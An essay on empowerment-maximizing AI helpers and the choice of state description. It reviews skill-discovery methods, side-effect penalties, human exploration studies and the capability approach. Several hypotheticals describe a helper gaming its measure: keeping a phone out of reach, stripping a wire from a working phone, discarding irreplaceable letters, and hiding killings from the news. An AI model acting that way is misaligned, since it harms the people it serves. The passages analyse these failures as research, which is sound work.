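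In most of the experiments, the discriminator received the full state, which is 111 numbers for the ant, a four-legged robot. A simulated runner learned to run forward and backward at various speeds, but also to do flips and fall over. Falling was rewarded like running because the discriminator could recognize either. A hopping robot learned to balance, hop and dive. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line.

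Eysenbach and colleagues trained a simulated ant's skills in two ways, giving the discriminator either the full state or only the ant's center of mass. The ant then had to visit five waypoints in order, with a reward only on reaching each one, while a separate controller picked a new skill every 100 steps. It did better with the skills learned from the center of mass. The robot and the reward formula were the same in both cases, so this is fairly direct evidence that many of the differences in the full state were no use for the task. Eysenbach and colleagues found the result unsurprising because the restriction adds information about which skills will be useful.

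In *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019) used the same restriction with a different objective, which rewards skills for having effects that are predictable as well as distinct. When they counted only the ant's horizontal position, each skill followed a more consistent path than when they counted the full state. The comparison is imperfect because the skills had two adjustable numbers in the first case and three in the second. They also report that the 2018 method needed the restriction to learn competitive navigation skills, and they applied the restriction to both methods in all their later tests with the ant.

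Restricting the description to position did not guarantee skills that a controller could use to steer the ant to a goal. The 2018 method's skills and the more predictable skills were both trained with this restriction, but the same kind of controller, choosing from one set at a time, succeeded only with the more predictable skills.

These tests also favored position because every task was to get somewhere, as in the grid world where Du and colleagues' helper moved blocks. If the ant had needed to press a button with one leg, a description with only horizontal position would not have distinguished pressing the button from standing beside it.

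### Why tiny differences are enough

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully different. Suppose a robot moves around a room 10 meters square, and the discriminator can tell two positions apart if they lie in different 10-centimeter squares. The room has 10,000 such squares, enough to distinguish 10,000 skills, or 13.3 bits. But 16 skills can provide at most 4 bits, and the robot can reach that maximum within a patch 40 centimeters wide, using a different square for each skill. Exploring the rest of the room would not increase the discriminator's reward.

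*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) attributes this problem to mutual information, which depends on probabilities and not on distances. This makes empowerment independent of units, but a step to the left and a walk across town can then count equally.

Park and colleagues therefore replaced mutual information with a measure that takes into account the temporal distance between states, which is the smallest number of steps an agent needs to get from one to the other. This distance stays the same if a designer renames the states or records them as images, as long as different states still have different records.

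Their method, METRA, learns an embedding φ, and each skill z is a direction in the space of embeddings. Moving from state s to state s′ earns

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Each time step may change φ by at most 1, so training can't inflate this reward by stretching the embedding. Two states n steps apart are at most n apart in the embedding. If z has length 1, a skill that bends a knee and ends five steps from the start can earn at most 5, while a skill that walks to a state 200 steps away can earn up to 200. The embedding has only a few dimensions, so training tends to use them for differences that take many steps to produce. For a legged robot, these are mostly differences in location.

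Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, three of which gave the agent only camera images. In two of those three, the agent controlled a legged robot, one four-legged and one humanoid, and only METRA learned to move around in varied ways. Park and colleagues did not restrict the training to position, but they colored the floors so that the robots could infer their location from the images, and they scored the legged robots by how much ground they covered. In the third image-based environment, a kitchen, they counted success on six tasks chosen in advance. The results are good evidence that temporal distance can pick out location without a designer naming it, but weaker evidence about environments where people care about something else.

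Levy and colleagues dispute the claim that mutual information is to blame. In earlier methods, the discriminator learns only from the agent's current behavior, so it underestimates how distinguishable a very different set of skills would be, which discourages the agent from trying one. With a more accurate estimate, their agents learned much larger skill sets than leading alternatives did.

Both sides could be right about the room, because sixteen skills fit in one corner, but an agent that can learn thousands has to use the whole floor to keep them distinct. A helper that maximizes true empowerment is like the second agent, since it isn't limited to 16 outcomes. The problem is that it counts every distinguishable outcome equally, and would do so even with better estimation.

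A helper that valued long temporal distances would have different priorities. In the house with the broken lamp panel, any two of the 256 lamp patterns are at most eight switch presses apart, while a walk to the far end of the garden may take 50 steps, so the helper would unlock the door before it fixed the panel. It would have less reason to fix the phone, because switching from a call to the florist to a call to the doctor takes only a few more presses than changing the lamps. It would even have a reason to keep the phone far from the person's chair, since moving the phone closer would shorten the distance to every call.

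METRA also handles permanent losses poorly. Its embedding uses the same distance in both directions between two states, so that distance is limited by the shorter path. A person can ruin a phone in one step by dropping it into the bath, so the embedding would place the working phone and the ruined one at most 1 apart, even if the phone can never be repaired. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this is too restrictive when many changes are hard to reverse, and suggest a distance that depends on direction.

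Other methods use different ideas of distance. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) assigned larger distances to changes that were hard to achieve with the agent's current skills, and its simulated robots learned to handle objects as well as move around. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) rewards each skill for visiting regions that other skills seldom visit. A helper can easily measure difficulty and novelty without asking anyone, but can't tell from either whether a person cares about the result.

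### Guidance from language and human feedback

More recent methods use information from people about which differences they care about. *COLLIE* (2026) argues that distance-based methods explore inefficiently when there are many states to visit because they ignore what people find desirable.

In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025), the designer describes desirable and undesirable behavior. A foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, scores the agent's current state against these descriptions, and the score adjusts the ordinary reward for distinguishable skills. If the designer lists falling over as undesirable, a fall can earn little reward even when the discriminator recognizes it perfectly.

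*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses preferences instead of descriptions. People compare examples of the agent's behavior, and training rewards skills for being diverse and for matching those preferences. An earlier method first used preferences to find promising regions, then learned skills within them. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) is another attempt to guide the search with human feedback.

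These methods keep the reward for variety but let people influence which kinds count. They train agents that act alone, but they are relevant to assistants because researchers would have had little reason to add human guidance if rewarding control alone had reliably led to useful behavior.

### Protecting green cells in SafeLife

A rough description may be good enough for an agent that only has to avoid doing damage. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the attainable utility preservation penalty in a much larger world than earlier work had used. Again, there is no person in the agent's world.

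The researchers used SafeLife, a game on a large grid of cells that live and die according to simple rules. The agent earns points for a task, such as creating gray cells in marked places or removing red ones. Most levels also contain fragile patterns of green cells, which don't affect the score. These patterns stand for things people care about but forgot to mention. At the end of an episode, they compared the green cells with how those cells would have looked if the agent had left them alone.

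For each action a in state s, the agent's penalty is

(λ / n) × Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

Here n is the number of other goals, known as auxiliary goals, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Qᵢ is how much the agent could expect to achieve on goal i after taking the action.

Turner and colleagues mostly used a single auxiliary goal and didn't design it by hand. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. An encoder then learned to compress each screen into one number, while another network learned to reconstruct the screen from that number. The auxiliary goal was to make the number as large as possible. Another version replaced the encoder's number with a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken screen.

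The table shows each version's side effects as a share of those caused by an agent with the same learning algorithm and no penalty.

| Task | Goal from the learned encoder | Goal from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | 28% | Only a small reduction |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About 100% |
| Create gray cells, with more green patterns nearby | 63% | Slightly worse than the learned encoder |
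| Create gray cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 52% |

In the last task, the agent with the learned encoder also earned 11% more points than the agent without a penalty. It was given no information about green cells. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve, so protecting the ability to achieve almost any goal also protects the patterns.

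The learned encoder did better than one with random weights, but the paper lists different penalty strengths for the two versions, so the encoder may not explain the whole difference. Turner and colleagues also tried codes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers on the easiest task. Longer codes, which can hold more detail, usually led to more side effects, probably because the resulting goals were harder for the agent to learn. However, a 16-number code showed promise when every episode used a new level. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one also gave poor results, which surprised the researchers because their earlier work in small worlds had found the opposite.

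This is the best evidence that a description can protect what people care about without representing it explicitly. But a helper can't simply adopt the penalty, because it applies to gains as well as losses. If the goals belonged to the person, the helper would be penalized for unlocking a door for them. Even in SafeLife, the agent stopped moving altogether when the penalty was too strong.

### What contrastive training leaves out

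Helpers that learn their own state description can have a different problem, called feature suppression. In contrastive training, a network may learn one easy way to match true pairs without learning other features.

Researchers have studied this mainly in image recognition, where a true pair usually consists of two altered copies of the same picture. If both copies keep the original colors, a network can match them by color and learn little about the objects they show. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) describes this problem and the usual remedy, changing the colors at random. To study cases without such a simple remedy, the paper adds competing features to the pictures, such as a handwritten digit on top of a photograph or extra channels of random bits that identify the picture.

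*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) used images with random bits to examine when one feature suppresses another. Adding more bits made suppression worse, and enlarging the embedding reduced it. The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that an easy but irrelevant feature can suppress a relevant one when the embedding is too small and the irrelevant feature varies more.

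The difficulty of the comparisons also affects what a network learns. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) tested images that varied in color, texture and shape. When the pairs were easy to tell apart, the embedding represented color well but texture and shape poorly. Harder pairs improved its representation of texture and shape but worsened its representation of color.

In the lamp panel example, suppose the panel works, someone sets the eight lamps at random each evening, and they stay that way until bedtime. The helper's network has to match a moment early in the evening with the correct later moment from a batch of 256. It would succeed 0.4% of the time by guessing at random, but about 63% of the time by comparing lamp patterns alone. If the record also shows the date, the network can match almost every pair without learning anything about phone calls.

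A small embedding could then keep the lamps and merge the calls, even if the designer had included calls in the record. A helper counting outcomes in that embedding would assign a large benefit to maintaining the panel and almost none to fixing the phone. The embedding could also drop the lamps if they were dim or rarely changed. It keeps features according to how easily they identify a moment, which has little to do with how much the person cares about them.

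*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* argues that an agent can't learn what to ignore from passive data alone and has to act to increase its control. This approach could remove the date but not the lamps. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) proposes training in stages, so that later stages pick up features that earlier ones missed. This could bring the calls back into the embedding, but the helper would still have to decide how much the calls matter compared with the lamps.

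The image experiments don't show how severe suppression would be in a helper, which learns from sequences of actions and outcomes. The Overcooked experiments suggest that a learned embedding can keep enough information to be useful in a simple simulated kitchen.

### What people explore

If people seek control over outcomes, their behavior might reveal which outcomes they count. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks et al., 2023) looked for this drive in 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover others, up to a total of 720. The only reward the game offers is the discoveries themselves.

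Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements that players can make by combining it with others. Combining life with clay produces "human", which leads to 83 elements, such as "love" and "ninja". Combining life with space produces "alien", which leads only to "UFO". The measure counts each named element once.

Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had high empowerment. The slope of this relationship was 0.47 for people. For simulated random play it was 0.04, which was not distinguishable from zero. Players were also more likely to continue after creating empowering elements. They were less likely to continue when they had recently had many successes, perhaps because people like to stop after a success. A combination of empowerment and curiosity about rarely used elements described their choices better than a single motive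 did.

The researchers then ran controlled experiments with simpler versions of the game. Players again preferred empowering elements when the elements had recognizable meanings, but not when they didn't. One explanation is that people care about control only when the outcomes mean something to them. A simpler explanation is that players couldn't guess which elements would be useful. Someone who has never heard of clay or life has no reason to expect that combining them will be useful.

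In either case, the study shows that people seek options when someone has already listed the meaningful elements of the world. It doesn't test whether they would accept a different list. If the game's designers had added 50 kinds of cookie dough, flour would have become much more empowering by this measure, but players might not have found it more interesting.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, studied a richer game, Crafter, in which players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. They analyzed play by 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults, who played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal or visible score. They used each player's recorded actions to calculate empowerment, entropy (the variety of situations visited) and information gain (the novelty of the actions tried).

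To calculate them, the researchers had to decide when two situations were the same. Their description recorded what was directly in front of the player, what the player was carrying, and any increase in health, food, water or energy. It left out decreases in health, so being wounded and escaping unharmed could count as the same outcome. It also left out the player's location and the arrangement of distant trees, and the researchers excluded actions that only moved the player. These choices are almost the reverse of those made for the ant, where researchers kept only location.

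Players with higher empowerment made more progress, measured by achievements such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. The journal version, *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (2026), reports that empowerment, entropy and information gain all rose with adults' progress. Empowerment and entropy also rose with children's progress, but the link with information gain was weaker. The 2025 version found no significant link with information gain, even for adults. Entropy rose quickly at first and then leveled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily.

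Part of the link between empowerment and progress may come from the choice of variables. Making a pickaxe is an achievement, and it also changes what the player carries. A description based on location might have shown a weaker link. Lidayan and colleagues also summed empowerment over every situation a player had experienced, so players who unlocked more of the game had more situations to count. They warn that their calculations are sensitive to the state description, and that people may simplify the world more effectively than the researchers did.

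They also recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyze, those who stated goals more often, such as needing to get a tree, tended to reach more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). Asking questions showed no such relationship. The sample is tiny and the analysis was exploratory, but the result fits the idea that children explore with particular goals in mind as well as a general wish for control.

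### A missing comparison

Both studies observed people acting without a helper. The lunar lander and coding-assistant studies tested helpers with real users, but neither compared state descriptions. None of these studies shows whether people are better off when a helper counts one set of differences instead of another.

Researchers could test this by giving each participant two helpers that differ only in their state description. In the lander game, one helper's bonus could depend on position and the other's on position and tilt, with the weight of each bonus tuned separately. But everyone in that game wants to land between the same two flags, so a better test would use a home or an office, where people want different things. It would record what each helper did for the person and whether the person had any use for it.

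## Whether asking people which differences matter is value learning

A designer who doesn't know which differences matter could ask the people the helper serves. Several approaches to the state description lead to this idea. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights of states from human feedback, Garnett ties the variety of options to people's practical interests, and recent skill-discovery methods let people guide what an agent learns. One could object that asking people brings back value learning (finding out what a person wants), which empowerment was meant to make unnecessary. Whether it does depends on what the helper asks.

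### Groups without a ranking

Suppose there are four possible outcomes: the person is talking to the doctor, talking to their daughter, sitting under lamp pattern A, or sitting under lamp pattern B. A helper that learns values would ask which of two outcomes the person prefers, while a helper that only needs a state description can ask whether the two are the same to the person. If the person says that only the lamp patterns are the same, the helper has three groups of outcomes.

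Asking people which differences matter to them sorts outcomes into groups but doesn't reveal which outcomes they prefer. Someone who longs to talk to their daughter and someone who dreads it could answer identically. If the answers divide four outcomes into three groups, six rankings of those groups fit the answers. Four outcomes can be grouped in 15 ways and ranked in 75, counting ties, so a complete grouping conveys at most 3.9 bits and a complete ranking up to 6.2.

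The answers still depend on what the person cares about, since a lighting designer might count patterns A and B as different. The word "same" is also ambiguous. Someone who would be equally happy with a cup of tea or a walk might call them the same, and the helper could then take either one away without lowering its score. Asking whether the person could ever have a reason to choose between them would be better, but that question is harder to answer because it covers possible wishes as well as present ones.

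People's answers about which pairs of states are the same don't always produce sensible groups. On a heating dial that runs from 15 to 25 degrees in steps of a hundredth of a degree, most people would call any two neighboring settings the same. If the helper merges every such pair, all 1,001 settings become one outcome, although 15 degrees feels very different from 25.

Even with sensible groups, the helper doesn't know how much each one matters. Suppose a gardener distinguishes twelve things to do in the garden but only two kinds of phone call, to the doctor and to a daughter. A helper that gives every group equal weight would unlock the garden before fixing the phone, even if the gardener would give up the whole garden to be able to reach the doctor. To choose correctly, the helper needs to know the gardener's priorities, and learning those priorities is value learning.

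### Questions about similar behavior

A helper can't ask about every pair, because 256 lamp patterns alone form 32,640 pairs. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (*SIRL*, 2023) trained a network to generalize from a limited number of answers, so that a robot could learn which features matter to people before it learned any one person's preferences. A person watches three movements of a robot arm and picks the two that are most similar. People find this easier than deciding whether two things are similar enough to count as the same.

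The network φ turns each movement into an embedding. The distance between two movements is

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖²

If the person picks x and y and leaves out z, training reduces this quantity:

max( d(x, y) − d(x, z) + α, 0 ) + max( d(x, y) − d(y, z) + α, 0 )

The loss reaches zero when x and y are at least α closer to each other than either is to z. Two very different routes across a table can therefore get similar embeddings if both keep the arm low and far from a laptop. The method resembles the contrastive training that Myers and colleagues used, but here people decide which pairs belong together.

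In one simulation, each movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, and the simulated person cared about only four features, such as the arm's height above the table and its distance from a laptop. With 1,000 answers, the embedding captured these features better than the alternatives and made new preferences easier to learn. With 100 answers, the best version did no better than chance at predicting preferences. Embeddings trained on preferences instead of similarity often did worse than a random, untrained network. Bobu and colleagues suggest that these embeddings had learned features that just happened to correlate with the preferences in the training data.

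Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each. The embedding trained on their pooled answers predicted the features that mattered about twice as well as a random one. It also helped the robot learn each person's preferences, and it worked about as well for someone whose similarity answers it hadn't been trained on. This is some evidence that people with different preferences can share a description. But the researchers had told the participants which two features mattered, so the study doesn't show that such questions can uncover a feature nobody has thought of.

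Choosing the two most similar movements out of three also reveals more than a grouping would. Suppose the first movement is low and near the laptop, the second is high and near it, and the third is high and far from it. Someone who pairs the second with the third treats height as more important than distance from the laptop. Some participants struggled with such trade-offs, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may affect the answers. An empowerment-maximizing helper could use the answers to learn how much a feature matters to the person, but not whether they want more or less of it. The helper would still need a cutoff to turn distances into separate outcomes.

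### Preferences guessed by a language model

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, used a language model to reduce the number of questions. In their example, a person tells a robot to throw away a can and demonstrates the task twice. In one demonstration the robot walks straight over a shirt on the floor, and in the other it walks around a drill. The instruction doesn't explain the detour, so the robot looks for a reason:

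1. It finds two demonstrations that differ even though a description based on the instruction alone treats the scenes as the same.
2. A language model, GPT-4, proposes preferences that would explain the difference, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability.
3. If one explanation stands out, the robot adopts it. Otherwise it asks the person.
4. The language model uses the preference to decide which objects belong in the state description.

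After training with the drill, a four-legged robot also walked around a laptop it had never seen. A description based only on the instruction would have left out both the drill and the laptop, so the robot could not have learned to avoid either. In simulated tests with nine hidden preferences, the new method tended to do better than the alternatives, but the difference was statistically significant for only four of the preferences. Twelve participants found that stating a preference in words took much less effort than picking the relevant features from a list.

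Current language models are far more capable than GPT-4 and would probably make better guesses. But "avoid electronics" gives a preferred direction as well as a feature. Even if a helper discarded the direction and recorded only that distance from electronics matters, it would have found that feature by guessing a preference. The later *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* also relies on people's preferences.

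### Goals weighted by what the person does

Although Heitzig and Potham weight all possible goals equally, they suggest a middle course between this and goal inference in their conclusion. The helper could start out ignorant of the person's goals, form beliefs by watching what the person does, and weight each goal by its current probability, p(g). For one person, power would then be

I(s) = log2 ( sum over all goals g of p(g) × C(s, g)^ζ )

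As before, C is the person's capability to attain the goal, and ζ gives extra weight to goals the person can attain reliably. If all n goals are equally likely, this is the original measure minus log2 n, so the helper's ranking of situations doesn't change. If one goal is certain, only the capability for that goal matters, and the helper becomes an ordinary assistant that serves an inferred goal.

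Suppose the goal set contains calling the doctor, calling the daughter, sitting in the garden and reading in the study. The study is already open, and the helper can either fix the phone or unlock the garden. The helper assumes that someone who wants to sit in the garden tries its door on 80% of evenings, and that someone with any other goal tries it on 10%. Each day it has no new evidence, it moves the probability of each goal halfway back to 25%.

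| What the helper has seen | Garden | Both calls together | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 50% | Phone |
| The person tried the garden door once | 73% | 18% | Door |
| The person tried it on two evenings | 96% | 3% | Door |
| Three more days without evidence | 34% | 44% | Phone |

Heitzig and Potham note that a designer could set how far the helper moves from empowerment toward goal inference by adjusting how fast it learns and unlearns. Unlearning might also end the deadlock that Du and colleagues observed when a helper had put a block on the person's goal. As the helper's beliefs fade, it would have a reason to open other cells, including the blocked one.

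The learned weights can correct some faults in the list. If someone has split a walk in the garden into five goals, the garden starts with too much weight, but regular phone use can gradually offset this. The weights can't add a goal that is missing from the list, though, and behavior provides little evidence about rare needs. A person who has had no reason to call the doctor or use the emergency exit gives the helper evidence against those goals. Heitzig and Potham's main proposal avoids this by not estimating anyone's actual goals.

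### Things that people care about but can't see

A person can only answer questions about outcomes as they understand them. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that people's values concern things in their own mental model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People infer these things from what they see and hear, so their values can depend on facts they will never know, such as whether a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily.

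Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, there is a genocide in an obscure country. Unless the AI already treats the genocide as important enough to point out, the person probably won't notice it and will rank that world about as high as one without it. If the person ranks worlds low only when mass graves appear in the news, the AI may learn to keep killings out of the news.

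The same failure affects questions about similarity. A recording of a call to the daughter and a recording of a call to a convincing imitation may sound alike, so the person would call them the same. The person would distinguish them if the helper explained the difference, but the helper would have to know that the difference was worth mentioning. Asking about the helper's actions instead of showing pictures only partly helps, because people can't foresee all of an action's effects and may lack the concepts to understand them. Wentworth gives the example of genetic engineering, which might not have fit a premodern thinker's model of the world.

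According to Wentworth, the main difficulty is working out what in the real world, if anything, corresponds to the things in a person's model. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) notes that this framing assumes an interest in something like value learning. A helper that maximizes empowerment would still face the difficulty, because although it doesn't have to know how much the person values a conversation with their daughter, it does have to know that the conversation and an imitation of it are different outcomes. On Wentworth's account, asking people to group outcomes instead of ranking them therefore removes only the easier part of the problem.

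The remaining part is harder for some helpers than for others. Wentworth grants that some concepts, such as "tree", correspond to patterns that even an alien could recognize, because knowing about one tree helps to predict others. Doors, phones and people are probably like this too. A household helper also needs to understand only the things it might affect. Asking about differences is therefore easier than full value learning when the helper can affect only a few familiar things, but this advantage shrinks as the helper becomes able to change things that people have no concepts for.

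### Whose answers count

Different people draw different distinctions. Suppose two people share a helper, and an evening can be quiet or noisy, and at home or out. One person cares only about location and the other only about noise. If the helper keeps every distinction that either person draws, there are four outcomes. If it merges any two evenings that either person considers the same, the mergers combine all four into one outcome.

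Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum disagree about a similar question in the capability approach, which judges a society by what its people are actually able to do and be. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), Nussbaum argues that an appeal to freedom in general is too vague, because some freedoms limit others, some are trivial and some are bad. She therefore lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment, and argues that a just society must guarantee everyone a minimum level of each. The list is open to revision, and each society can fill in the details. Nussbaum explains in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) that her theory doesn't try to assess the whole quality of life.

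In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), Sen rejects a "fixed and final" list of capabilities for every purpose. Poverty statistics and human rights, for example, may call for different capabilities, and Sen wants public discussion to select and weigh them in each case. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), Sen adds that this discussion requires impartiality that extends beyond national borders.

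Nussbaum's list would help a designer choose between the phone and the lamp panel, because a call to the doctor serves bodily health and a call to a daughter serves affiliation. But software that interpreted "control over one's environment" literally could count all 256 lamp patterns, so someone still has to decide which outcomes belong under each of the ten headings. Sen's approach would suit an office assistant that books shared meeting rooms, since colleagues could discuss which features of the calendar matter. It is less practical for deciding what to repair in one person's home this evening.

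Sen and Nussbaum warn against relying only on what people say they want, because people can adapt their wishes to unjust conditions. People's answers about which outcomes are similar could adapt in the same way. Someone whose family has kept them indoors for years may say that everywhere beyond the front door is the same to them. A helper that accepted this answer would treat the whole town as one outcome and would have little reason to unlock the door. If the helper instead used a list that includes freedom of movement, it would protect that option without requiring the person to use it.

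This is a strong reason to have some protections that don't depend on the person's answers, but it doesn't show that a philosopher should write them. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen's procedure is also perfectionist, meaning that it rests on assumptions about what makes a life good. If Jansson is right, replacing a list with a discussion doesn't avoid such assumptions, and a written list is easier to inspect and dispute.

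### Trivial and meaningful help

London and Heidari's *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) applies the capability approach to AI systems that assist people. It represents a possible way of living as a list of activities and conditions, such as reading, having company or being in good health, and distinguishes three sets of possibilities.

| Set | What it contains | Does fixing the phone or the lamp panel improve it? |
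|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Every available way of living that is relevant to a plausible life plan | The phone does. The panel does only if some plausible plan involves its patterns. |
| Real freedom | The ways of living that keep the person above a minimum in every basic capability | The phone does if it gives the person access to medical help they would otherwise lack. |
| Maximal life plans | The ways of living that no available alternative beats by the person's own considered values | The phone does if it lets the person live better by those values. The panel does if lighting matters to them. |

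Improving only the first set is a weak benefit. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for a phone to play music. Help becomes meaningful when it improves one of the other two sets. Even the first set depends on a value judgment, because someone has to decide which life plans are plausible.

One way of living beats another if it is at least as good for every goal the person values and better for at least one. Suppose the person values health and family. Calling the doctor scores 3 for health and 0 for family, calling the daughter scores 0 for health and 3 for family, and both lamp patterns score 0 for each. Each call beats both lamp patterns, but neither call beats the other. The helper can therefore ignore the lamps without knowing whether health or family matters more. To do this, it needs more than a grouping of outcomes but less than a complete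 ranking.

It is still value learning, because the helper has to know what the person values and how each outcome serves it. London and Heidari also distinguish a person's considered values from passing desires, which makes the learning harder. They offer the model as a shared vocabulary for AI developers and ethicists, and don't currently intend it for automatic checks by software. Heitzig and Potham object that this approach needs a deep understanding of meaning, and that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile.

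London and Heidari treat the person's values as fixed and leave changes in values to later work. One of their examples shows that a difference can also come to matter because someone's body changes. A two-story house is safe for someone with strong legs but may become unsafe as they grow old. At 40, the person may say they don't care whether they can sleep upstairs or downstairs. If the helper then recommends a renovation that removes the only downstairs bedroom, the person may have to leave the house at 80.

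Asking again every year would reveal that the difference now mattered, but it wouldn't bring the bedroom back. A more cautious helper could ignore a difference only while someone can still undo the change. That rule would protect the bedroom, though it would also keep many differences that nobody will ever care about.

### When a wrong description does as much harm as a wrong goal

A helper that wrongly infers that the person wants silence has a reason to disconnect the phone. A helper whose state description leaves out calls has no such reason. It may neglect a broken phone, but the person is no worse off than without a helper. Counting options also never gives an option a negative value. If the helper adds an option the person dislikes, they can usually decline it, whereas a helper pursuing a wrong goal may itself bring about an outcome they dislike.

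This advantage disappears when the helper can use something the description omits to increase something it includes. If the lamp panel needs a wire, the helper could take it from a working phone. The repair adds 8 bits, and losing the phone subtracts nothing if the description omits calls. A reward function that included lighting but not calls would lead to the same act. If the helper destroys something irreplaceable this way, such as old letters it throws out to clear a path, the person can't correct the mistake afterward.

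Heitzig and Potham expect their own measure to miss some aspects of power, and warn that full maximization could drive these into bad states, as in systems that maximize reward. They therefore have the robot favor higher-scoring actions without always choosing the best one. The odds of choosing one action over another are

2^(β × difference in score)

where β sets how strongly the robot maximizes. If taking the wire scores 8 bits more than leaving it, the odds of taking it are 256 to 1 when β is 1, and about 1.7 to 1 when β is 0.1. The lower setting gives the phone some protection, but it also makes the robot less likely to carry out repairs that are clearly worthwhile.

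A state description that records too much can be as harmful as one that records too little. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example of the useless toggles, the robot gives up the useful options to provide extra ones, so ignoring the extra ones doesn't help the person. The robot is in effect pursuing the wrong goal because of how the state is described.

A designer can reduce these risks by using the description to set a limit instead of a target. Heitzig and Potham mention a robot that helps its current user with an inferred goal but is not allowed to let total human power decline in the long run. If the description includes calls, this limit could keep the robot from disconnecting the phone when it wrongly infers that the user wants silence. But a limit on the total would still let the robot disconnect the phone if it made up for the loss with more lamp patterns.

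A stricter rule would forbid the helper from removing any group of outcomes that the person regards as distinct. To follow this rule, the helper would need only the person's answers to "Are these the same to you?", because it would never have to weigh one group against another. But the rule would forbid cooking the last eggs for dinner. The helper could then ask whether the person would rather keep them for breakfast, and it would need to learn about the person's values only when it can't avoid a trade-off.
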